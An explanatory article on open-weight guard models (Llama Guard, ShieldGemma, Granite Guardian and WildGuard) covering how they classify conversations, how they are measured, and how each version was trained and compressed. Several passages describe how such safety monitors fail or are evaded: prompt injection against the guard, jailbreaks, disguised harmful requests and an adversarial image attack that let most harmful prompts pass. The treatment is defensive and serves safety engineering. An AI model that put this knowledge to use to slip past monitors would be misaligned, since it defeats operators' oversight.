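# Open-weight guard models and their versions: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard

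## What a guard model does and what makes up a version

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify the messages in a conversation between a person and an AI system as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It runs separately from the chat model that talks to the user. A company with a customer-service assistant might pass every question through a guard before the assistant receives it, every answer before the customer sees it, or both. The guard returns a short verdict, and the company's own software then acts on it, for instance by blocking the message or logging the case for a human reviewer.

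Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and WildGuard, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, followed in 2024. All four families are open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. As Stepanov and Smechov observe in *Opir* (2026), all four are also general-purpose language models fine-tuned to write out a structured verdict, usually with the policy included in the input.

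### Why a chat model may need a separate classifier

Chat models have safety training, and most refuse openly harmful requests. But their developers set that behaviour during training, according to their own rules. An operator who wants stricter rules about medical advice, or looser ones about weapons in a military history course, would have to retrain the chat model or hope that instructions in its prompt are enough. Attackers also find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. A separate classifier gives the operator a second check that they can adjust or replace without changing the chat model.

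Meta's guide for Llama 2 users recommended guardrails on all of a chat model's inputs and outputs. The obvious candidates were the tools that websites already used to moderate comments and posts, such as Google's Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) identified several shortcomings in these tools. None of them distinguished between assessing a user's request and assessing an AI system's answer. Each tool enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not fine-tune the tools for their own purposes because they could access them only over the internet. The tools also used models that were small by 2023 standards.

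The training data is also a problem, because comment moderation deals mostly with hate speech and abuse, whereas a chat model can also give someone a working plan for a burglary in polite language. Stepanov and Smechov cite earlier work with ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, showing that classifiers trained on social media posts did much worse on chatbot traffic.

Each check by a guard requires at least one more run of a fairly large model, typically with 7 to 22 billion parameters according to Stepanov and Smechov. (Their paper introduces a smaller competitor, so they have a reason to stress how much computation guards need.) A guard built on a language model also shares the weaknesses of language models, so it is not fully independent of the failures it is meant to catch. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may be susceptible to prompt injection, in which the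 text under review contains instructions that change the classifier's behaviour.

### Checking inputs and checking outputs

Input filtering means classifying the user's message before the chat model answers it, and output filtering means classifying the answer before the user sees it. The guard's tasks are called prompt classification and response classification, respectively, and the same guard can usually do both.

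An input filter stops an unsafe request before the chat model generates an answer, which saves computation, but it cannot catch a harmful answer to a harmless question. An output filter can, and it also lets the chat model respond safely to an unsafe request. If someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, for example, the model may refuse or suggest calling a locksmith, and neither reply needs blocking. However, the operator has to wait for text to check, which is awkward for a service that displays answers word by word.

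*Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for the fourth generation, reports that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures and warns that others may see different results, so this is weak evidence on the size of the effect. The direction makes sense, however, because an input filter blocks every request it classifies as unsafe, including those the chat model would have handled properly.

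Those cases are common enough to matter. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and had four models answer them. Only 45% of the final answers were unsafe, even though two of the models were copies deliberately modified to refuse less. The gap would presumably be wider with ordinary chat models. On the same benchmark, 16 of the 18 guards did better on prompts than on final answers, which is a possible reason why input filtering might also remove more violations.

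A guard model needs the user's message to classify a response, because the same response can be fine in one exchange and harmful in another. For example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, the first Llama Guard policy classifies even an entirely supportive response as inappropriate unless it provides links to health resources.

Meta notes that running both filters adds security. It also doubles the number of guard calls, and either filter may block harmless content.

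### One call, step by step

A call to Llama Guard is a piece of text that the operator's software assembles from a template. Inan and colleagues describe four ingredients.

The guidelines are the most important part. They are a numbered list of categories, each with a plain description of what is and is not allowed, and the guard is supposed to consider only those categories. In the current template, which appears in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, an operator can supply category names alone or with full descriptions, and can rewrite the descriptions.

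A phrase in the instructions also sets whether the guard assesses messages from the "User" or the "Agent", Meta's word for the chat model. Changing "User" to "Agent" switches the same model from prompt classification to response classification.

The conversation follows, between markers that show where it begins and ends. For prompt classification, Meta requires the software to leave out the chat model's answer. For response classification, it must include both the user's message and the answer. If the conversation has several turns, the template limits the requested verdict to the last message from the named speaker.

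The prompt ends with the output format. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If it writes "unsafe", it must list the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

Inan and colleagues illustrate this with the user question "How do you buy a tiger in America?" For the input check, the software names the user as the speaker to assess and includes only the question. The guard returns "safe" because a question about buying an animal falls under none of the categories. The chat model in the example then answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." For the output check, the software names the agent as the speaker to assess and includes both messages. The guard returns "unsafe" and the code O3, which stands for Criminal Planning in the example's list, so the output check catches advice that an input filter alone would have let through.

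A guard model's yes-or-no verdict is based on a probability. A language model writes text in units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The first Llama Guard's vocabulary has "safe" and "unsafe" as single tokens, so the first token of the answer determines the verdict. The guard's score is the probability of "unsafe" at that position.

An operator compares the score with a threshold, above which an item counts as unsafe. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.35 and "safe" a probability of 0.65. Anyone who reads only the generated text will see "safe". Using the same model, a homework service for young children might set its threshold at 0.2 and block the message, while a research tool for criminologists might set it at 0.8 and allow messages with much higher scores.

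The method can also score one category at a time. If the software puts only that category into the guidelines, the first token's probability is the category's score. The drawback is that each category needs a separate call.

Some software does not pass the score on. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a wrapper (code that makes the guard easier to call) that returns the verdict and category codes but leaves the score field empty. An operator using such a wrapper has no threshold to adjust.

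The other families vary the wording. IBM's Granite Guardian answers a question about one criterion, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, with "yes" when the risk is present and "no" when it is absent. Recent versions also have a "thinking" mode that writes out the model's reasoning before the verdict. This gives reviewers an explanation, but the operator pays for many more tokens. Newer guards still read a score off one token. Mistral's Shieldstral, which The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* covered in August 2026, turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between zero and one.

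### How to measure a guard

Testing a guard requires a set of messages that people, or other models, have already labelled as safe or unsafe. The common measures all count agreements and disagreements between the guard and those labels:

- **Recall** is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe.
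- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Recall is calculated only from unsafe items and the false positive rate only from safe ones, so the proportion of unsafe items in the test does not by itself change either. Precision is calculated from both kinds, and F1 is calculated from precision and recall, so precision and F1 both change with that proportion. This matters a lot when comparing published scores. For example, if a guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, it catches 80 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. Its precision is then 80 out of 125, or 0.64, and its F1 is 0.71. The table repeats the calculation for two other proportions of unsafe messages.

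| Unsafe messages in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Safe but flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

All three rows describe the same guard. Benchmarks tend to resemble the bottom row, since their builders want plenty of unsafe examples. A public service whose users mostly ask ordinary questions may be closer to the top row, where three out of four alarms are false. An operator who knows roughly how much of the traffic is unsafe can redo this arithmetic from recall and the false positive rate, but not from F1 alone.

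All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it can raise recall and the false positive rate, but never reduces either. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the choice of a single threshold. The tester plots precision against recall at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect guard scores 1. A guard that assigns scores at random gets an AUPRC of about the share of unsafe items in the test, so AUPRC also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items.

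Inan and colleagues used AUPRC to compare Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Each did better on the test whose labels followed its own policy. A low score can therefore mean that a guard misses harmful content, or that the guard and the test define harmful content differently.

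Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, a more recent guard, had 69% recall, an 11% false positive rate and an F1 of 61% on English responses. It missed about three in ten unsafe responses in Meta's in-house test. Wu and colleagues measured an F1 of 63% for the same model on final answers in English and Chinese, and The Decoder reports 69% from Mistral's set of text benchmarks. The three tests differ in policy, content and the mix of safe and unsafe items, so the F1 scores can differ without any of them being wrong.

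### What a release consists of

A version number covers several parts, and the makers can change some of them while leaving others alone.

The **base model** is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model that the makers fine-tune to create the guard. It determines much of what the guard can understand, including languages and background knowledge. Companies often base their guards on their own chat models. Granite Guardian 3.0 8B started from Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024), and its successor started from Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, according to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*.

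The **training data** consists of labelled example messages. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. For Granite Guardian, IBM combines human labels with synthetic examples.

The **taxonomy** is the list of content categories, and the **policy** is the set of rules for what is allowed within each one. Two guards that both have a weapons category can still classify a question about how gunpowder works differently.

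The **prompt and output format** is the template that the operator's software must fill in and the form of the model's answer. Small differences in the format can cause mistakes without any error message. The third category was Criminal Planning in the tiger example, but in Llama Guard 4 it is Sex-Related Crimes, with the code S3. Software that reads only the digit would file the zoo theft under the wrong heading.

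**Size**, measured in billions of parameters (B), affects a model's speed and the hardware it needs. Some releases come in several sizes. The smallest Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. Meta still recommends this model for small devices, even though Llama Guard 4 is newer.

The **licence** sets the terms of use. IBM releases Granite Guardian under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Meta releases Llama Guard 4 under its own, more restrictive Llama 4 licence. Anyone who distributes a product that contains the model must display "Built with Llama", and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for permission.

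Releases differ in which of these parts they change. In Granite Guardian 3.2, IBM (2025) cut the model's size by 30% and added "verbalized confidence", which expresses in the output how certain a verdict is. Granite Guardian 4.1 has a new base model and additional risk definitions, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents it as a direct replacement for version 3.3.

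The table lists the main releases in the four families. "Retrieval" means answers that a chat model bases on documents it has looked up. Granite Guardian can check these answers for unsupported claims. "Tool calls" are commands that a model sends to other software.

| Release | Date | Base model | Size | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Dec 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7B | Text prompts and responses |
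| Llama Guard 2 | Apr 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8B | Text prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | Text prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | Text prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 3 11B-vision | Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 11B | Prompts with text and one image; responses |
| Llama Guard 4 | Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12B | Prompts with text and several images; responses |
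| WildGuard | Jun 2024 | Mistral 7B | 7B | Text prompts and responses; whether a response is a refusal |
| ShieldGemma | Jul 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Text prompts and responses |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mar 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | 4B | Images |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Oct 2024 | Granite 3.0 Instruct | 2B, 8B | Text prompts and responses; retrieval |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | Dec 2024 | Granite 3.1 Instruct | 2B, 8B | Text prompts and responses; retrieval; tool calls |
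| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | Feb 2025 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, slimmed down | 5B | As 3.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Aug 2025 | Granite 3.3 8B Instruct | 8B | As 3.1 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Apr 2026 | Granite 4.1 8B | 8B | As 3.1, with more risk definitions |

The date for Llama Guard 4 is the day it appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) gives this as 29 April 2025. The months for Granite Guardian match the timeline in LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*.

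Companies do not always release new guard models alongside new chat models. IBM released a new generation of chat models in August 2026, but IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announces only language and speech models. Late that month, IBM's *Granite* product page still offered Guardian 4.1. In early 2026, Meta's documentation described Llama Guard 4, by then almost a year old, as the company's latest safeguard model.

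## How Llama Guard was rebuilt on each Llama generation

Meta builds each Llama Guard by fine-tuning a recent general-purpose Llama model, rather than the previous guard, on labelled conversations. Meta has already used many of these conversations to train earlier guards.

### Version 1: a training set from scratch

Inan and colleagues had to assemble a training set for the first Llama Guard because it had no predecessor to borrow from. For prompts, they used only the person's first message from each conversation in a set that Anthropic had collected for its research on harmlessness. One of Meta's internal Llama models then wrote new answers, some cooperating with the request and others refusing.

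Meta's red team labelled the prompt and the response in each exchange separately, recording whether each was safe and which category it belonged to. This let the same exchange train the guard to classify both prompts and responses. The red team also removed badly formatted examples, which left 13,997 exchanges.

About half of the collection was safe (7,228 prompts and 6,550 responses), but the unsafe half was spread very unevenly across categories. Criminal Planning accounted for 3,915 prompts, Guns & Illegal Weapons for 166 and Suicide & Self-Harm for only 89. Inan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the data for evaluation, which left roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing. With so few examples, the guard must rely mostly on its base model to recognize self-harm.

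That base was Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three available sizes, which Meta chose mainly because it is cheaper to run. Fine-tuning took 500 steps, or about one pass through the training data, on a single machine with eight GPUs. This is far less computation than pretraining a language model, which helps explain why Meta can retrain the guard on each Llama generation, although the expert labels in the training data are harder to replace.

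### Version 2: old conversations, new labels

In April 2024, Meta moved to Llama 3 8B for Llama Guard 2 and kept the training conversations from version 1. The old labels no longer fitted because Meta had replaced its six categories with eleven from the MLCommons list. Meta reports in the model card that it obtained new labels for these conversations, but does not specify whether people or a model assigned them.

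Meta also made some of the old examples harder by using Llama 2 70B, a larger chat model, to rewrite their policies so that the correct label switched between safe and unsafe. These examples train the guard to use the policy text.

Meta probably also trained the guard on some new conversation data. It tested the guard on the version 1 evaluation set together with held-out samples from "additional Llama 3 safety data", which suggests that the rest of that data was used for training.

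Reusing data can also contaminate tests. When Meta prepared to evaluate the new guard on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, it found that the guard's training set overlapped with the BeaverTails test set because both started from Anthropic's prompts. A guard trained on test questions may score well without generalizing, so Meta made its own split of BeaverTails to keep the training and test data separate. Later versions inherit the same English data, so anyone who tests them on a benchmark with Anthropic prompts should check for the same overlap.

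### Version 3: more languages and tool use

Llama Guard 3 8B, released in July 2024, is built on Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's model card describes the inherited English data as Llama 2 and Llama 3 answers to Anthropic's prompts. Llama 3 was not public when the first Llama Guard came out, so the English set had apparently grown since.

Meta's new data includes conversations in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, some collected from people and others generated with language models. It also includes harmless prompts, in several languages, that chat models are likely to refuse. For example, one of Meta's sample inputs for the guard asks how to "kill" a process in Linux, which a model could mistake for a question about violence. Labelling such prompts as safe should reduce false positives.

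The remaining additions cover tool use, because Llama 3.1 can call a search engine and run code, and either ability can produce harmful output that ordinary chat data does not contain. For search, Meta had Llama 3 answer prompts using results from the Brave search engine. For code, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and a second model, which had no safety training, wrote programs that complied with them. Meta chose safe requests that were close to being unsafe, again to limit false positives.

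*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the whole model family, reports that the guard's training set also used data from the safety training of the chat models. Because those models often refuse adversarial prompts, Meta reworded its instructions to get more unsafe answers. Llama 3 then labelled the answers. Both people and Llama 3 helped clean the data, and the human labels for prompts were slightly better, especially in borderline cases.

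Using Llama 3 to write many of the examples and label the answers saves a lot of expert time, but it makes the guard less independent of what it checks. The guard is also a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, so if Llama 3 fails to recognise some kind of harm, the examples, the labels and the guard may all have the same gap. Human cleaning reduces the problem, but Meta does not report how much of the data people reviewed.

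Meta also released a quantised copy of the 8B guard, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This made the model more than 40% smaller but its weights less precise. F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.936 on English responses. It fell more on responses in other languages, from 0.862 to 0.851, because the quantised guard caught slightly fewer unsafe responses.

### A guard for phones

In September 2024 Meta added two much smaller guards, both built on Llama 3.2 1B. Meta trained the ordinary 1B version on the English and multilingual data but not the tool-use data, according to its model card. The other, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, is meant for mobile devices. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes how Meta compressed the model in several steps, some before fine-tuning and some during it.

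Meta first pruned the model. It ran about 1,000 batches of text through the model to measure how much the layers and their individual units contributed to the result, then removed the least important ones. The pruned model had 12 layers, each with 6,400 hidden units in its feedforward block, and 1,123 million parameters in total.

Meta then fine-tuned this smaller network using distillation. Besides learning from the correct labels, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the network learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model, Llama Guard 3 8B, assigned to each possible token. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 for one message and 0.99 for another, the small model can learn that the first is less clear-cut, which the label alone would not show. Meta reports that this step improved the model substantially.

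Meta also shrank the output layer. Llama models can write about 128,000 different tokens, and the output layer needs 2,048 weights for each. A guard uses only 20 of these tokens, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the parts of the category codes, so Meta kept the weights for those 20 and deleted the rest. This cut the layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000 without changing the verdicts.

Finally, quantisation reduced each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte. About 860 million parameters remain after the cut to the output layer, so they should take up roughly 430 megabytes. The paper gives the model's size as 440 megabytes.

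In English, the compressed guard has about the same F1 as the ordinary 1B version (0.904 and 0.899). But across the ten languages in Meta's comparison, F1 rose in five, fell in four and stayed the same in one, while the false positive rate rose in seven. Hindi had the largest drop in F1, from 0.680 to 0.564. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the false positive rate rose from 6.8% to 15.2%. An operator whose users speak languages other than English would need to test the compressed guard in each of them.

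### A guard for images

The third variant, Llama Guard 3 11B-vision, is built on Llama 3.2 11B Vision and judges conversations that include an image. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, explain that existing text data could not cover such conversations, so Meta collected prompts that people had written for particular images. Meta then used its own Llama models to generate harmless and harmful answers, with jailbreaks helping to produce the harmful ones. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest chat model, assigned the labels.

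Meta also reused text conversations from the Llama Guard 3 training set by attaching a dummy image to each. The combined data contained 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. Fine-tuning ran for 3,600 steps, with one image per prompt.

Images make prompts harder to judge. If someone uploads a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the prompt is safe depends on which object they mean, and the guard may be unable to tell. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking the chat model's response in such cases, since it usually makes the meaning clear.

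Attackers can also manipulate the images. Chi and colleagues took 100 harmful conversations with images and altered the pixels to make a "safe" verdict more likely. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 raised the share of harmful prompts that the guard classified as safe from 21% to 70%. The share for harmful responses rose less, from 6% to 22%, probably because the guard relies mostly on the response's text. The attack requires the guard's weights, which Meta publishes.

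### Version 4: a pruned Llama 4 Scout

By late 2024, an operator who wanted the best available checks on both text and images needed two guards with different base models. This was because Meta had built its Llama 3 vision models by connecting an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers) to a finished text model through additional layers. Llama 4 processes text and images together in one network from the start, so Meta could replace both guards with a single one.

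However, Meta chose Llama 4 Scout as the base, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called routed experts, and a small network, called a router, that selects among them for each token. Scout's layers also have a shared expert, which processes every token.

The mixture-of-experts design saves computation because most of the experts are idle for any given token. But all of them normally have to be in memory, which is a drawback for a guard that may share hardware with a chat model. Meta wanted a guard that could run on a single GPU.

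Its solution was to remove most of Scout. Meta's model card describes the procedure:

1. Start with the pretrained version of Scout, whose mixture-of-experts layers each contain one shared expert and sixteen routed experts.
2. Delete all sixteen routed experts and the router from each of these layers.
3. Keep the shared expert, with its weights, as the layer's only block. The layer is now "dense", meaning that every token passes through the same weights.
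4. Fine-tune the resulting 12-billion-parameter model on safety data, with no further pretraining.

Meta pruned the 1B guard by measuring which parts mattered least, but here it removed a whole type of component without ranking the individual experts. The shared expert was the natural part to keep because it had helped process every token of Scout's pretraining, about 40 trillion according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

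Removing the routed experts presumably damages the model, because the rest of the network was pretrained to work with their output combined with the shared expert's. Fine-tuning then has to repair that damage while also training the model to classify. A guard can probably tolerate this better than a chat model could, since it only has to write a short verdict. Meta reports results for the finished guard, but not for the pruned model before fine-tuning or for a dense model of the same size pretrained from scratch, so it is impossible to tell how much the pruning hurt performance.

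The fine-tuning data came largely from version 3. Meta combined the training sets of the 8B and vision guards, then added prompts with multiple images, mostly between two and five, and multilingual data, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. The final mix had about three text-only examples for every example with images.

The guard's capabilities reflect the data. Version 4 can judge several images at once, which version 3 could not, but it supports the same languages. Meta tested the guard mostly on prompts with a few images, typically three, and warns that performance may differ with many more.

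SecurityWeek reported that Meta announced Llama Guard 4 together with LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guards, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for prompt attacks. Meta also offered Llama Guard 4 through its own hosted service, so developers could use it without running the model.

### What carries over from one release to the next

The table separates the new starting weights of each release from the labelled data it inherited.

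| Release | Starting weights | Data carried over | Data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | None | 13,997 labelled exchanges |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | Version 1 training set, relabelled | Examples with rewritten policies; probably Llama 3 safety data |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | English data | Seven languages; search and code; harmless prompts that models tend to refuse |
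| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | English and multilingual data | None reported |
| Llama Guard 3 11B-vision | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Text data from Llama Guard 3 | Conversations with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | Data from Llama Guard 3 8B and 11B-vision | Conversations with several images; more multilingual data |

Rebuilding the guard on a new base model can bring abilities that would be difficult to add to an old guard, such as understanding images. The labelled conversations can be reused because they don't depend on any particular network. A message about making explosives is as useful for fine-tuning Llama 4 as it was for Llama 2, provided the label still matches the policy.

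The inherited data also has weaknesses that a better base model does not fix. The oldest prompts date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and some of the answers come from Llama 2-era models. Current chat models write differently, and people ask them for different things. If the original red team misjudged a type of message, the mistake can remain in later versions unless relabelling or cleaning corrects it.

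Meta usually changes the base model and the training data in the same release, so when a new guard scores better than the old one, the published results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the newer Llama model and how much from the additional examples. Training the new base on the old data would help separate the two effects, but Meta has not published such a comparison.

### After Llama Guard 4

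Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest release. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a Llama Guard 5, and news coverage of Meta's open-weight releases in August and October mentions no new guard, though a minor release could have gone unreported. There is also reason to doubt that a successor is coming soon, because Meta's newer language models belong to a different series, Muse.

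The first Muse model was a break from the Llama models. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* reported in April 2026 that it was proprietary and that Meta had disclosed neither its size nor its architecture. Nobody outside Meta could therefore have fine-tuned a guard model from it.

Meta has since partly reversed course. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) called a partial return to open development. On 15 October it released an open-weight version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* quotes Meta's AI chief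 Alexandr Wang as saying that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

Existing Llama Guard users lose nothing directly. The Llama 4 licence has no expiry date, although it ends if a user files certain intellectual-property lawsuits, and Meta can end it if a user breaks the terms. Older versions also remain available. Their Hugging Face pages listed monthly downloads of about 155,000 for Llama Guard 4, 62,000 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 5,900 for Llama Guard 2.

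Without a successor, Llama Guard 4 will become outdated. Its knowledge comes mainly from Scout's pretraining, and Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election misinformation may require current facts. Its training data will also lack new kinds of misuse. Meta may have less reason to fix this than it once did. It presented Llama Guard 3 as a companion to Llama 3.1 for developers who would run both themselves, but Meta can protect a closed model with unpublished safeguards.

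If Meta continues the series, Muse Glimmer would be a plausible base. It is dense, so it would not need the restructuring that Scout did. It accepts text and images, and its training data covers more than 100 languages. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* lists judging the output of other models among its intended uses. Its size is a disadvantage, since it has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama Guard 4 and takes up nearly 20 gigabytes even with 4-bit weights. The open version of Muse Spark is far too large to use directly as a guard, but its licence allows developers to distil smaller models from it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

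Other developers could build a guard on Muse Glimmer without waiting for Meta, but Meta has released only the weights of its own guards, not the labelled conversations used to train them. The nearest substitute for that data would be Llama Guard 4's output, much as Meta used the 8B guard to train the phone version. The Llama 4 licence permits this if the name of any distributed model begins with "Llama". Llama Guard 2 would be a poor choice because it is older and Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using its output to improve language models outside the Llama 3 family.

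## How IBM rebuilds Granite Guardian

Like Meta, IBM makes new guards by fine-tuning its newer language models on labelled examples. But IBM usually starts from a chat model, whereas Meta starts from a pretrained one, and IBM gives the guard the chat model's version number. Granite Guardian's job has also changed far more than Llama Guard's. Version 3.0 checked for harmful content and for faulty answers in retrieval systems, while version 4.1 can check a text against almost any rule an operator writes.

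### How far the numbering holds

IBM built each of the main 8B guards (versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 4.1) from the 8B Granite model with the same version number. Its model card for the latest guard, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, lists Granite 4.1 8B as the base model.

Version 3.2 follows the rule only in part. IBM made its 5B guard by shrinking Guardian 3.1 8B, so it contains no Granite 3.2 model. IBM first called it Granite Guardian 3.1 5B, with a release date of 22 January 2025, then edited the model card to change the name to 3.2 and the date to 26 February (misprinting the year as 2024). The smaller guard, *Granite Guardian 3.2 3B-A800M*, does follow the rule. IBM fine-tuned it from the Granite 3.2 chat model of the same size, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 800 million of its 3 billion parameters for each token.

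For the 4.0 generation, IBM published guard functions as add-on weights for a small chat model, Granite 4.0 Micro, instead of a standalone Guardian model. IBM released Granite 4.2 in August 2026 without a guard, so Guardian 4.1 remained the latest version.

IBM has not kept updating every size. The 2B guard stopped at version 3.1, the 5B and 3B guards stopped at 3.2, and the standalone guards since then have all been 8B. An operator who chose a small guard to save memory can't upgrade to a newer one of the same size.

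### Where the training examples come from

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the data behind version 3.0. IBM took the first user message from conversations in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset, which is the same kind of source Meta used. Two older Granite models and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x7B then wrote new responses, producing 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

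IBM sent the pairs to DataForce, a company that supplies human annotators. Three people independently labelled each pair, judging the prompt and the response separately and assigning risk categories to both. The paper lists 18 annotators, all in the United States. The annotators agreed most about unethical behaviour in prompts (0.894) and least about jailbreaking (0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses). The lower agreement on jailbreaking is unsurprising, because recognising a jailbreak often means guessing what the user intends. One of IBM's examples of a jailbreak prompt is a question, asked "out of curiosity", about how people choose their passwords.

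For the next batch, IBM looked for difficult examples by running an early version of the guard on about 11,000 new pairs and finding those where the probabilities of "Yes" (unsafe) and "No" (safe) were close. The guard had classified only 409 responses as unsafe, so IBM balanced the batch by choosing 400 "Yes" cases and 600 "No" cases. If the 400 came from those 409, IBM took nearly all of them, so difficulty really affected only its choice of "No" cases.

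Annotators also labelled a final batch of about 2,000 pairs from synthetic data, bringing their total to roughly 10,000. Meta had somewhat more human-labelled pairs for the first Llama Guard.

The synthetic data covers situations that are rare in hh-rlhf. Mixtral models generated harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" a tennis ball. They also generated plainly harmful requests, then disguised them using 24 strategies, such as splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces for the chat model to reassemble. IBM added jailbreaks found by programs that searched for prompts that bypass the safety training of Mixtral and Granite models.

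For retrieval, IBM took documents and questions from public question-answering datasets and had a language model write faulty versions. One example uses a passage about the singer Peggy Seeger, an American who had lived in Britain for more than 30 years. The question is what nationality her husband's wife was, and the correct answer is "American". The generated alternatives each illustrate a different fault:

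- "She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years" is true but does not answer the question, so it trains the guard to check **answer relevance**.
- "She is British" contradicts the passage, so it trains the guard to check **groundedness**, meaning whether the document supports the answer.
- A new question about the name of Seeger's father cannot be answered from the passage, so it trains the guard to check **context relevance**, meaning whether the retrieved document suits the question.

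Later model cards describe the hh-rlhf data and DataForce labels in almost the same words, which suggests that IBM reuses them, much as Meta does. The cards give less detail about new data. Version 4.1 is much better at applying rules written by users, but IBM does not describe the training examples it used for this.

### From chat model to score

IBM tried fine-tuning both the pretrained Granite 3.0 and the instruct version, a chat model already trained to follow instructions. The instruct version made the better guard. Padhi and colleagues suggest that its safety training had already taught it to distinguish desirable from undesirable output. If so, the guard's performance comes partly from the chat model's earlier training as well as from the labels.

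IBM also changed how to calculate the score. A model may divide its probability among several spellings of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", and reading only one of them would understate the risk. Granite Guardian 3.0 looks at the 20 most likely first tokens and adds up the probabilities of all the variants:

probability of risk = Y ÷ (Y + N)

Here Y is the total probability of tokens containing "yes" and N is the total for tokens containing "no", regardless of capitalisation. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "yes" has 0.10 and "No" has 0.35, the probability of risk is 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 0.61. Counting only the capitalised forms would give 0.56.

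### Cutting the 8B guard to 5B

Guardian 3.1 8B has 40 layers, which process the text one after another. IBM removed 12 of them, which cut the number of parameters by about 30%.

To choose which layers to remove, IBM compared each layer's input with its output using cosine similarity. A value close to 1 means that the layer barely changes the direction of its input, so the model may work without it. IBM considered only layers between the 10th and the 30th because it regards the first layers as necessary for extracting features from the text and the last for reaching a decision.

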